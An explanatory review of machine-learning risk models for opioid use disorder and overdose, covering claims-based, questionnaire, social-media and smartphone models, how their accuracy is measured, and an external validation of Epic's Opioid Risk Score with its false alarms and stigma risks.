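# Machine-learning risk models in addiction and overdose prevention: benefits, privacy costs and the labelling of individuals

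## What do these models predict, and how are they built?

Risk models in addiction care use data about a person to estimate their chance of an event connected with drug use, such as an overdose in the next three months. The data usually come from insurance claims, electronic health records (the digital files of a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and clinical notes) or prescription drug monitoring programs, which are US state databases of the controlled drugs dispensed to each patient. Some models also use surveys and smartphone apps. The model's result for each person, a number or category, is called a risk score. Health services, insurers and researchers hope that these scores will help them reach people before they overdose or become addicted. Most of the tools in use and most of the trials are American and concern opioids, the family of drugs that includes prescribed painkillers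 such as oxycodone as well as heroin and fentanyl.

### Four prediction tasks

"Predicting addiction" can mean any of four tasks, and they need different data and fail in different ways.

Detection estimates something that is already true of a person but unknown to the clinician. In *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, Frimpong and Hlormenu (2026) describe a tool that a health system used to screen more than 51,000 hospitalised adults for opioid use disorder (OUD), a pattern of opioid use that causes significant impairment or distress. A clinician can check a detection the same day by talking to the patient.

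Predictions of a first disorder are harder to check because the event lies in the future. The model in *Wisdom of the CROUD* (Reps, Cepeda and Ryan, 2020) made its estimate just before a patient received a first opioid, giving the chance that a disorder would be recorded within the following year.

Overdose is a separate outcome from addiction, because someone who takes a prescribed opioid with a sedative can overdose without being addicted, and many people with OUD do not overdose in a given year. Sun, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting overdose among individuals prescribed opioids using routinely collected healthcare utilization data*, predicted overdose month by month from US commercial insurance claims. Benitez-Aurioles, Ramirez Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of machine learning algorithms*, modelled opioid-related deaths among British patients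 with non-cancer pain.

Relapse and dropout models make predictions about people already in treatment. Previct Alcohol, a commercial platform for people with alcohol problems, has included relapse prediction since 2021 and can notify a caregiver when it predicts a relapse. Frimpong and Hlormenu describe a model that used repeated smartphone surveys to predict non-prescribed opioid use and whether patients would stay in treatment.

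In practice, detection and prediction overlap. *Patient-Reported Survey Data Improve Prediction of Opioid Use Disorder* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used data from volunteers in All of Us, a US research programme that combines health records with surveys, to predict the first *recorded* diagnosis of opioid use disorder (OUD). Of the people who received that diagnosis, 6.8% had a previously recorded opioid overdose, compared with 0.1% of the rest. Some of those diagnosed very probably had the disorder well before a clinician recorded it, and for them the model was detecting an existing condition.

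### The size of the problem and the treatment gap

US overdose deaths are falling from a very high level. In *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provisionally estimated 69,973 deaths in 2025, down from 81,313 in 2024. Deaths involving opioids fell from 55,296 to 44,564. For the twelve months to March 2026, CDC (2026) put the total at 67,798, down 12.3% from the year before. The decline is uneven across counties. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where deaths rose over the same period and 842 where they fell. Nearly half of all counties had no trend available because CDC withholds very small counts.

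Far more people live with a substance use disorder than die of an overdose. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for substance use and mental health services, estimates from its 2025 household survey that 4.0 million people aged 12 or older had opioid use disorder (OUD) in the past year. OUD prevalence has declined since 2021, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026). Only 623,000 people with OUD (15.7%) received medication for it. Across all substances, 47.2 million people needed treatment and 84% of them received none. Among people with alcohol use disorder, 2.6% received medication. The survey relies on self-reports and excludes people living in institutions, including prisons. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) reports that one in 12 people with drug use disorders worldwide is in treatment. The share is one in 23 among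 women and one in nine among men.

This gap is the usual argument for prediction, since services could offer help sooner if they knew who was at risk. The argument is stronger in some settings, such as hospitals. Frimpong and Hlormenu cite estimates that substance-related problems affect 15% to 25% of hospitalised adults and that routine screening finds fewer than half of the cases, so a better detector could plausibly help there. But many untreated people already know they have a problem. Among those in the SAMHSA survey who felt they needed treatment and did not get it, 82.5% thought they should have handled their use on their own, 68.4% were not ready to stop or cut back, and 41.4% worried about what other people would think or say. A risk score removes none of these obstacles, and careless scoring could make people worry more about what others think.

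The drugs have changed too, which matters for any model that depends on prescription records, because pharmacy claims don't include pills bought on the street. Mandapati, Cardenas Tovar and colleagues (2026), in *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder*, trace the American crisis from prescribed pills in the 1990s and 2000s through heroin to illicit fentanyl from about 2014, and then to fentanyl combined with stimulants. Nearly half of overdose deaths now involve more than one drug.

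### Building an overdose model from insurance claims

Lo-Ciganic, Huang and colleagues (2019) built one of the early machine-learning models of overdose, described in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Algorithms for Predicting Opioid Overdose Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. They used 2011 to 2015 claims from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Claims are the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to the insurer. The data predate most of the fentanyl era, so the model is a historical example, but later groups still follow the same steps.

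From a random 5% of Medicare members, the researchers kept adults in the traditional fee-for-service programme who had filled at least one opioid prescription. They excluded people with cancer, people in hospice care and anyone who had ever joined a private Medicare Advantage plan, since the claims might not show all the care that plan members received. That left 560,057 people with a mean age of 68. Because everyone in this group had filled an opioid prescription, the model offers no evidence about people who use heroin or fentanyl and have never filled one.

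The researchers divided each person's history into three-month windows, starting from the first opioid prescription, and used the information in one window to predict an overdose in the next. This length matched the quarterly reviews that health plans and prescription monitoring programs commonly carry out. People stayed in the data even if they stopped taking opioids. Using all the earlier windows instead of only the latest one gave similar results.

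Lo-Ciganic and colleagues counted forward from a date that a clinic would know, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted backwards, taking the 6, 12 or 24 months before a first OUD diagnosis or, for people without one, before their most recent medical visit. Counting backwards is a reasonable way to find out which information helps predict OUD, but a clinic cannot do it because it does not know the date of a future diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that using different reference dates for people with and without a diagnosis may have made the groups differ in how much history was available.

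For each window, the Medicare team computed 268 predictors. Many described the prescriptions: total and average daily dose, the number of prescribers and pharmacies, early refills, and overlap with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Others covered age, sex, race, disability, low-income subsidy, diagnoses and emergency visits. Some measured things outside the patient's own conduct, such as the prescriber's specialty and prescribing volume and the poverty rate of the area. In one of the two best models, the ten most important predictors included total dose, a past diagnosis of an alcohol or drug use disorder, age, and the state where the patient lived, so two people with identical prescriptions could get different scores because they lived in different states.

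The model is also trained to predict a recorded outcome, in this case a billing code for opioid overdose, fatal or not, from a hospital stay or an emergency department visit. The overdose was the main diagnosis in 80% of cases; in the rest, it was listed alongside another main diagnosis, such as a different drug overdose. The data would not include overdoses that friends reversed at home with naloxone, the medicine that counteracts opioids, or deaths of people who never reached a hospital. Over the whole study, 3,188 people, or 0.6%, had at least one recorded overdose.

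Other models use even looser outcome definitions. Reps and colleagues counted a diagnosis of "unspecified drug abuse" as a stand-in for OUD, and Jiang and colleagues note that their comparison group included people whose disorder no clinician had recorded. A model trained on such data partly learns to predict who gets diagnosed.

Finally, the researchers split the people at random into three equal groups of about 186,700. They fitted the models on the training group, refined them on the testing group and measured accuracy on the validation group, which had played no part in the fitting. A separate group is needed because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data and be far more accurate there than on other people. Jiang and colleagues used the names the other way round, tuning on a "validation" set and keeping a "test" set, 20% of participants, for the final measurement.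 A random split tests a model on people from the same source and the same years. External validation, on people from another place or period, is a tougher test, and the Medicare paper did not include it.

### From predictors to a score

Lo-Ciganic and colleagues compared five methods on these data. Two of them, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, are used in much of the work in this field.

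Logistic regression gives every predictor a weight. For each patient, the software multiplies the predictors by their weights, adds the results to a fixed starting value, and converts the sum *z* into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the starting value is −5, which is a risk of 0.7% on its own, and that a high daily dose adds 1 and an earlier substance use disorder adds 1.5. A patient with both has a sum of −2.5 and a risk of about 7.6%. Training finds the weights that best fit people whose outcomes are already known. A common refinement penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero and leaves a shorter list of predictors. Reps and colleagues reduced a penalised regression of this sort to a score with eight variables. *Development and validation of a risk-score model for opioid overdose* (Heo, Lee and Ah, 2022), a South Korean study, turned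 13 predictors into points that a clinician could add up.

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the total dose was above a certain level and, if so, whether the patient also filled more than three benzodiazepine prescriptions. Each path ends in a group with its own estimate. One small tree gives crude estimates, so boosting adds many in sequence. The software fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, adds a small fraction of its output to the running total, and stops when further trees no longer improve predictions on the tuning data. Jiang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds. The final total becomes a probability much as it does in logistic regression. Boosted trees can give a high dose more weight in one kind of patient than in another without anyone specifying this beforehand, but nobody can find the reasons for a score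 in a short list of weights.

Some tools that clinicians use are ordinary regression models. One is the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), which the US health service for veterans uses to estimate the risk of overdose or suicide-related events. Lo-Ciganic and colleagues list it among the earlier models that did not apply advanced machine learning. A patient who is told that such a tool is "AI" learns little about how it works.

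### Measuring accuracy

This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will develop opioid use disorder (OUD) within a year. The base rate, the share of the population in which the event occurs, is therefore 5%. A model gives each patient a score, and the clinic flags everyone who scores above a chosen threshold.

| | Develops OUD | Does not develop OUD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
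| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the event, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. PPV matters most to a flagged patient, and it is easy to confuse with the other two. In this example, the model is wrong about seven in ten of the people it flags despite its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that share rises as the event gets rarer.

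Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the clinic raised it until the model flagged only 60 people, and 25 of them were future cases, the PPV would rise to 42% and the sensitivity would drop to 50%.

The c-statistic, which many papers call the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the 50 who develop OUD has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the 950 who do not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the Medicare data, logistic regression reached 0.75, a penalised version 0.84, boosted trees 0.90 and a deep neural network 0.91. The penalty alone therefore produced a good part of the improvement over plain regression. The differences are less certain than two decimal places suggest, because the evaluation included only 91 people with an overdose. Jiang and colleagues found a similar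 ordering when they used two years of health records without the surveys, with 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.93 for the best boosted trees. Their neural networks for sequences of events generally did worse than the trees.

A model can have a high AUC but a low positive predictive value. The Swedish national study *Risk factors for the development of opioid use disorder* produced a risk score with an AUC of 0.85, but only 7% of the people with scores in the top tenth developed the disorder.

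Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 people a 10% risk, about ten of them should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. In the Korean study, there were 866 overdoses among 1.75 million patients, roughly one in 2,000, but the researchers picked four comparison patients for every case, so one person in five in their data had overdosed. The study's c-statistic of 0.84, which measures ranking, can still be valid with that design, but the raw probabilities would be far too high for ordinary patients unless someone corrected them.

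### Risk groups and what follows from them

Lo-Ciganic and colleagues then sorted the validation group into three levels of risk. They set the lower boundary at the score where the sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest, and called everyone below it low risk. They called the 5% of people with the highest scores high risk, a cutoff they chose for its clinical usefulness, and everyone in between medium risk. With boosted trees, there were 11 overdoses in the next three months among the 144,860 people in the low-risk group, 26 among the 32,415 in the medium-risk group, and 54 among the 9,411 in the high-risk group.

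More than half of the overdoses thus occurred in a twentieth of the population, but more than 99% of the high-risk group had no recorded overdose in that period. The researchers calculated the scores by multiplying the model's predicted probability by 100, so a score could easily be misread as a person's percentage chance of overdose. The median score in the high-risk group was 83.8, more than a hundred times the observed rate of 0.57%.

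The model did better than the rules it was meant to replace. Medicare's safety measures flagged patients for prolonged high doses, for using at least four prescribers and four pharmacies, or for combining opioids with benzodiazepines. Over twelve months, those rules flagged 87 of the 297 people who overdosed, while the neural network's high-risk group included 269. This was partly because the network flagged more people (15,186 against 9,281), but a higher share of them also went on to overdose (1.8% against 0.9%).

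A risk score is not a diagnosis. To diagnose OUD, a clinician establishes that a particular person's opioid use is causing impairment or distress. A screening interview is shorter, but the person can still answer, explain or object. A score comes from records, often without the patient's knowledge, and describes how often an event happened to other people with similar records. It does have practical advantages, since it needs no extra time or disclosure from the patient. Frimpong and Hlormenu also point out that clinical judgement varies and is open to bias, that stigma leads patients to under-report, and that busy clinics administer questionnaires inconsistently. But where the recorded outcome is a clinician's diagnosis, the model is trained on the same uneven judgement it was supposed to avoid.

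A score also does not identify a cause. The Swedish researchers found signs that some of the same factors led both to an opioid prescription and to OUD, so some people with high scores would have developed the disorder even without the prescription. Withholding opioids from people with high scores would therefore prevent fewer cases than the scores predict.

The response to a flag depends on who receives it. Lo-Ciganic and colleagues list the programmes that health systems and insurers already ran for patients they considered high risk: phone calls from a case manager, naloxone, referral to an addiction specialist, a requirement that the insurer approve a prescription in advance, and "lock-in", which restricts a patient to particular prescribers or pharmacies. Their group has since shifted towards tools for doctors to use when seeing patients. *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven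 opioid overdose risk prediction tool* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for primary care records, and *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a randomised trial of prompts to doctors. A doctor who sees a high score may offer naloxone or talk about safer use, but may also cut the dose or refuse the prescription.

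The harm from a mistake varies widely across these actions. A person who would never have overdosed loses little by being offered naloxone, while a person in severe pain may lose a great deal if a prescriber refuses to prescribe. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk*, which describes a model of new OUD among patients in Florida, lists delayed care, unnecessary monitoring and stigma as consequences when simple rules misclassify people, and a wrong flag from a complicated model can have the same effects. The threshold for flagging someone therefore has to depend on the action. In the Medicare data, boosted trees set to catch 90% of overdoses flagged 28 of every 100 patients. When set to leave 90% of patients who did not overdose unflagged, they flagged nine of every 100 and caught about three-quarters of the overdoses. The first setting might suit offering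 a free naloxone kit but would be very hard to defend for lock-in.

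## What can questionnaire answers tell about a person's drug use?

Insurance claims and prescription records miss drugs bought on the street and people who avoid doctors. Self-reported data from surveys, questionnaires or apps can fill part of that gap and cover matters that rarely reach a medical file, such as loneliness or a bad relationship with one's parents. Some researchers report accuracy above 95% using such answers. However, most questionnaire models identify people who already use drugs, which is much easier than predicting who will start.

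### Recognising users from a single questionnaire

*The Five Factor Model of personality and evaluation of drug consumption risk* (Fehrman, Mirkes and colleagues, 2015) is an early example, and other researchers have since reused its data. Fehrman ran an anonymous online survey between March 2011 and March 2012 and recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants invite people they know. Of the 2,051 adults who took part, the researchers dropped 166 who failed an attention check. Among the remaining 1,885, about 55% lived in the UK and 30% in the US, 91% were white, and 60% had a degree or professional certificate.

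The participants rated 60 statements that measure five personality traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They also filled in two shorter questionnaires on impulsivity and sensation-seeking and gave a few personal details. Then they reported when they had last used each of 18 substances, including heroin and chocolate, by choosing one of seven answers from "never" to "in the last day". The list also contained Semeron, a drug that does not exist, to catch people who exaggerate. Nine people claimed to have taken it, all of them among the 166 who had failed the attention check.

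In the main analysis, a "user" was anyone who had taken the drug in the past ten years. The researchers tried eight methods with different combinations of ten characteristics and kept the best result for each drug. For heroin, the best result came from a decision tree that used only age, gender and impulsivity and had a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 73.0%. Alcohol was the hardest substance to predict, probably in part because 96% of the sample drank it.

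The heroin results are weaker than they look. In the sample, 212 people, or 11%, had used heroin, and Fehrman and colleagues acknowledge that drug users were over-represented. Even with so many users, the reported sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 28% of the people the tree picked out had used heroin. In a population where 1% had used it, the figure would be about 3%. The researchers also chose the best combinations from the 1,023 that ten characteristics allow, using the same test scores they then reported, so some of those combinations' advantage is probably luck.

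Recruitment also created patterns in the data. Predicting heroin use only from whether someone lived in the US gave a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 75%, nearly as good as the decision tree. Fehrman and colleagues attributed this mainly to who took part, and left country out of the models. But the same recruitment could have distorted the links with age, education and personality, which they kept in the models. The personality differences were also modest. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, heroin users averaged 54.6 for neuroticism and everyone else averaged 49.5, so many non-users scored higher than the typical user.

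Palicki and Azad (2021), in *GA-SVM for Evaluating Heroin Consumption Risk*, improved on the heroin result by adding people's answers about other drugs. They used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. They chose its questions and settings with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of candidate combinations, keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and repeats this for many rounds. Their most accurate model had a sensitivity of 81.4% and a specificity of 95.3%, although the averages under the same settings were 72.5% and 93.4%. Using only the answers about cocaine and methadone gave a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 94.2%.

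Methadone is a standard treatment for heroin addiction, so some respondents may have taken it because they had used heroin. Palicki and Azad instead treat the link as a disturbing sign about prescription medicines, though they acknowledge that they did not know who had a prescription. Their most accurate model also kept the answer about Semeron as a predictor. Nobody can have taken Semeron, so the search must have picked up either careless answering or a chance pattern.

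A Bangladeshi study, *Predicting Individual Substance Abuse Vulnerability using Machine Learning Techniques* (Islam, Sarker and colleagues, 2021), reported even higher accuracy, with a logistic regression that distinguished patients with substance use disorders from healthy people 96.7% of the time. The model used 18 of the 36 multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote after reading the literature and consulting local psychiatrists. Several of the 36 concern family conflict, such as whether the parents live apart and whether the family often curses the person for failing to meet expectations. Others cover religious mindset, failed love, friends who have taken drugs, and attitudes, including whether the person hates drug addicts and believes that drugs relieve mental stress. The whole dataset held answers from 486 people.

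However, the two groups differed in more than their drug use. The researchers interviewed the patients in person at rehabilitation centres in Dhaka, because stigma had made volunteers scarce, while the healthy group answered online. People may well describe their faith or their parents differently to an interviewer than on a web form. People in rehabilitation also have reasons to feel dissatisfied with life and work that are unrelated to why they first took drugs. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise people in rehabilitation.

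Islam and colleagues also chose the number of questions by comparing accuracy on the test group, which again favours lucky results. They report that this group had 162 people, but their percentages only fit a group of 122. If the group had 122 people, the 18-question model classified just two more of them correctly than the 17-question model. They suggest using the "vulnerability" score to select people for counselling, though they never observed a healthy person developing a problem.

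Neither survey followed anyone over time. Fehrman's participants described their personality in 2011 or 2012 and their drug use over the preceding decade, so the drug use that the model "predicts" had already happened. The survey would show the same association between impulsivity and heroin use whether impulsive people are more likely to try heroin, years of heroin use made people more impulsive, or a hard childhood led to both. To forecast drug use, researchers would need to question people who have never taken the drug, wait, and count who starts. A high score from a one-time survey means that someone resembles people who use drugs or have used them. It does not give the probability that they will use drugs in the future. The score could still help with detection, but a clinician with time to give a 60-item personality questionnaire could also ask about heroin use directly.

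### Adding surveys to health records

Jiang and colleagues tested whether survey answers improve a prediction when the medical record is already available, which is closer to what a health service would need to know. They used data from 267,747 All of Us programme participants with a recorded opioid medicine, of whom 15,287 (5.7%) had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder (OUD). The surveys asked about work, housing, alcohol and drug use, health, daily functioning, stress and discrimination. The researchers trained eight types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, on data from the 6, 12 or 24 months before each person's reference date. For each model and time period, they compared health records alone with health records plus surveys, and adding the surveys improved the result in all 24 comparisons.

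Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for positive predictive value (PPV), and recall for sensitivity. Each threshold gives one pair of these values. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 80% with a PPV of 30%, and the higher one gave 50% with 42%. Plotting the pairs for every threshold produces a curve, and the area under it is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores the base rate, here about 0.057, so a model that produces many false alarms can score low even when its c-statistic is high. Because the score depends on the base rate, a result from this sample cannot be compared directly with one from a population where OUD is rarer.

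The best model used LightGBM, a program for boosted decision trees, and 24 months of data. Adding the surveys raised its precision-recall area from 0.6219 to 0.6603, a gain of about four percentage points in average positive predictive value, and raised its c-statistic from 0.928 to 0.943. Across all the comparisons, the gain in precision-recall area ranged from 0.0087 to 0.0505.

These improvements are useful but small. With health records alone, extending the period from 6 to 24 months raised LightGBM's area from 0.5277 to 0.6219, more than twice the gain from the surveys. Logistic regression gained the most from the surveys but still reached only 0.4176. The 24 improvements are also weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be, because all the models used the same participants and any quirk in the survey data could have helped every one of them.

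The questions that mattered most often were about recreational drug use, difficulty concentrating, the ability to run errands alone, and employment. Asking people about drugs is therefore informative here too. Some of the other answers probably reflect illness and poverty. Among participants who reported an income, 69% of those with an OUD diagnosis had less than $25,000 a year, compared with 29% of those without one.

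### Missing answers as a signal

The biggest doubt about the All of Us result is who had answered the surveys at all. Jiang and colleagues counted anyone who gave at least one response, including an explicit refusal to answer, in the period before the reference date.

| Period before the reference date | People with an OUD diagnosis who had responded | People without one who had responded |
|---|---|---|
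| 6 months | 9.5% | 21.6% |
| 12 months | 14.6% | 36.9% |
| 24 months | 21.7% | 60.7% |

The 24-month counts work out to an OUD diagnosis in about 2% of the people who had responded and about 11% of those who had not. A model could therefore separate a low-risk group from one with about five times the risk using only whether each person had responded. Respondents with OUD also answered fewer questions, a median of 28 compared with 77 for other respondents.

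The choice of dates could produce much of this difference. The reference date for people with OUD was their first diagnosis, which could come before they joined the programme because health records can go back further. Anyone diagnosed before joining could not have answered the programme's surveys by that date. For everyone else, the reference date was their latest medical visit, which is much more likely to come after joining, when there has been time to fill in several questionnaires. People with OUD may also be less inclined to complete surveys, perhaps because they are ill or have unstable housing. Explicit refusals can explain little of the difference, since the typical respondent in both groups skipped no more than one question.

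Jiang and colleagues filled missing survey values with the median, but a model may still be able to detect which answers were missing. They gave each answer option its own yes-or-no column. If a question has four options and none was chosen by more than half of respondents, the median for every option is "no". A person who never saw the question is then recorded as having chosen none of the options, a pattern that nobody who picked an answer could produce. A flexible model can learn to associate that pattern with opioid use disorder (OUD).

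The researchers say that some of the gain may come from who responded, and they recommend separating this from what people answered. One simple test would be to add only whether each person had responded to the records-only model and see how much of the improvement appears. The researchers' analysis of which data mattered most cannot separate the two effects. It ranked surveys second, behind laboratory measurements, at 24 months, but they measured importance by shuffling the survey data among participants, which moves the missing answers along with the actual ones.

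If missing answers account for much of the gain, the gain may disappear in a clinic, where people leave forms blank for other reasons, such as lack of time or poor English. It would also be hard to justify raising someone's risk score for skipping an optional survey.

### Social media posts

Researchers have also tried to avoid questionnaires by analysing what people write. For *AI-based analysis of social media language predicts addiction treatment dropout at 90 days*, Curtis, Giorgi, Ungar and colleagues (2023) recruited 504 people from outpatient treatment programmes that did not use medication. The patients shared their Facebook data and completed a standard interview on the severity of their addiction. The researchers used the previous two years of posts and the information collected at intake to calculate each patient's risk of dropping out. According to *Hot Off the Press* (2023),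 a bulletin of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), nearly 80% of the patients with low-risk scores were still in treatment after 90 days, compared with only 20% of those with high-risk scores.

Unlike the personality survey, this is a forecast, because the posts came before the outcome. A programme can also act on it, for instance by giving a patient more support in the first weeks. But only 269 of the 504 people who had agreed to take part had written enough on Facebook to be included, so the method could not be used for almost half of them. It also predicts dropping out, which is not the same as using drugs again.

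*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a 2026 review of the technology behind chatbots, overextends Curtis and colleagues' result by citing it as a suggestion that real-time language monitoring could identify people who need more help. Curtis and colleagues analysed old posts once, at the start of treatment, and did not monitor anyone in real time. A model that works on two years of text may do badly on a single new message.

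It is also hard to tell from a social media post whether and how a person uses drugs. For *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023), Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts on substance use to sort 600 posts from opioid forums on Reddit into six groups: medical use, misuse, addiction, recovery, relapse and not using. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.46 among four experts on the first half of the posts and 0.62 between two experts on the second half. After the researchers removed posts without a majority verdict, their best model matched the experts 71% of the time on the clearer posts that remained, or 77% if a person had first highlighted the relevant passage. Newer language models may do better, but they cannot resolve cases where the post itself is ambiguous. In *Language, Social Support, and Recovery-Stage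 Transitions in Opioid Use Disorder on Reddit* (2026), Yu, Chen and Chi have since tried the harder task of predicting when people move from one stage of recovery to another.

### Questions several times a day

A questionnaire at intake cannot track a risk that changes within days. In *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment to Monitor Opioid Use and Overdose*, Gautam, Paudel and colleagues (2026) argue that infrequent assessments capture overdose risk poorly because behaviour and circumstances change so fast. Ecological momentary assessment means asking people short questions repeatedly in daily life, usually by phone.

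In *A longitudinal observational study with ecological momentary assessment and deep learning*, Heinz, Price and colleagues (2025) studied 62 patients at a Californian health system who were taking buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid use disorder. For 12 weeks, an app prompted them three times a day to answer questions about such things as pain, mood, cravings, recent drug use and who they were with. A neural network used seven days of answers to predict whether a patient would next use non-prescribed opioids, miss medication or leave treatment. The researchers trained a separate model on each set of questions.

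For non-prescribed opioid use, the c-statistic ranged from 0.62 with questions about sleep to 0.97 with questions about substances used in the last hour. The 0.97 needs caution because the model was using a person's earlier answers to predict their later answers to the same questions. Questions about mood, a more informative test, reached 0.91 with a PPV of 38%, so about six in ten warnings were wrong. Predictions of self-reported missed medication were poor whichever questions the researchers used, with PPVs between 9% and 18%.

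The testing was also lenient. Heinz and colleagues trained the network on one week of answers, tested it on a week that began slightly later, then trained it on that week too and repeated the process. The final prediction in each test was new to the model, but the patients were the same 62 people throughout. The results therefore show how well the model could follow patients whose earlier answers it had been trained on, but give no direct evidence of how well it would work for a new patient on the first day.

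Missing answers were a problem here too, since patients missed about 30% of the prompts. When training the model, the researchers counted a missing answer about drug use as use, which is common in addiction studies, but gave those periods less weight. They left missing outcomes out of the accuracy figures. A model trained this way may still learn to treat missed prompts as a sign of drug use. Sometimes they are, but patients also miss prompts because they are working, asleep or out of battery. Heinz and colleagues compare a false alarm to a false positive on a urine drug test, which can damage a patient's trust in the clinic and lead to unnecessary follow-up.

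Other teams are now testing how to respond to such warnings. *Identifying risk factors for drug use recurrence with ecological momentary assessment* (Mahoney, Finomore and colleagues, 2026) describes a feasibility trial that combined phone questions and wearable devices with support from peer recovery specialists.

### Why people under-report

All these models depend on people telling the truth about their drug use, even though admitting it can do them serious harm. Palicki and Azad, citing research on pregnant women, point out that anonymous web surveys typically understate drug use. Patients who give their names have stronger reasons to keep quiet. They may fear that a doctor will stop a prescription, that an employer will find out, or that the authorities will take their children away. These fears are plausible, since Heinz and colleagues list loss of employment and termination of parental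 rights among the problems associated with OUD.

Under-reporting distorts both the model and the measurement of its accuracy. If 100 of 1,000 people use a drug and 40 of them deny it, a model that correctly identified all 100 would seem to be wrong about 40, and its measured PPV would be 60%. A model that identified only the 60 who admitted their use would appear perfect, although it missed the other 40. Training on self-reported use pushes a model towards missing the people who deny their use.

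False answers are likely to become more common once the answers have consequences. Fehrman's participants could admit to using heroin anonymously. If a clinic used the same questions to decide who gets opioids, patients in pain would soon learn which answers to avoid, and the accuracy measured in the anonymous survey would no longer apply. Personality questions offer little protection, since it is not hard to guess how a careful and contented person would answer.

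Asking about Semeron, an invented drug, can expose people who overstate their drug use, but researchers need a physical test to identify people who understate it. *Implicit opioid associations in OUD treatment* (2026) collected urine and saliva results alongside three phone prompts a day, and in some cases counted a positive test as a day of opioid use. Such tests detect only fairly recent use, and a positive result can also come from a prescribed medicine. Testing also removes much of the advantage of self-report, because patients who have to provide a urine sample have less reason to believe that the questions are only there to help.

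## How often are scores from medical records wrong, and about whom?

A health service can use medical records to calculate a score for every patient, without relying on patients to answer questions honestly. The score can still be wrong, and developers usually measure its errors on their own data, so tests of finished tools by other researchers on other patients are especially useful. In 2026 one group published a large test of a score built into widely used American records software.

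### Epic's Opioid Risk Score

Epic sells electronic health record software with prediction models that hospitals can switch on. It developed its Opioid Risk Score in 2019, according to *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, an article in the magazine Filter. The score estimates the chance that a primary care patient will be diagnosed with opioid use disorder (OUD) or have an opioid overdose within the next year.

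*External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 704,764 patients with their outcomes over the next 12 months. The patients were aged 18 to 75, had visited a primary care clinic between April 2021 and December 2022, and had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. They came from three health systems, one in Minneapolis, one in rural Pennsylvania and one in a rural area on the Minnesota–North Dakota border.

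| | OUD diagnosis or overdose within 12 months | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

The study's abstract gives 699,926 patients in the "neither, not flagged" cell, which would make the total too high by four. The table instead uses the counts from Anson's Pain News Network article, *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, which add up.

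The model flagged 185 of the 2,362 people who had an event, a sensitivity of 7.8%. Of the 2,665 people it flagged, 6.9% had an event, so about 13 in every 14 flags were false alarms. Its specificity was 99.65%.

Anson reports a "false positive rate of 92.2%" among high-risk patients, but 92.2% is the share of events that the model missed (2,177 of 2,362). Of the model's flags, 93.1% were wrong. The false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of people without an event whom the model flagged, is 0.35%. All three figures come from the same table, so a vendor or a critic could make the tool look good or bad by choosing among them.

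Overall accuracy is even less informative. Epic's model classified 99.34% of the patients correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 99.66% of them.

Flagged patients were about 22 times as likely to have an event as unflagged patients (6.9% against 0.31%), but the unflagged group was so much larger that it accounted for 92% of the events. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist whom Anson interviewed, worries that the score could falsely reassure clinicians about unflagged patients as well as stigmatise flagged ones.

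### How a good c-statistic can go with a very low sensitivity

The model's c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.815. Hooker and colleagues call this excellent, but that rating seems hard to reconcile with a sensitivity of 7.8%.

A model can have a high c-statistic but low sensitivity because the c-statistic depends on the order of all the scores, while sensitivity depends on the threshold. Epic's threshold was so high that only 0.4% of patients exceeded it. A patient who later overdosed might have scored higher than 95% of the others, which would raise the c-statistic, but still have been far below the threshold.

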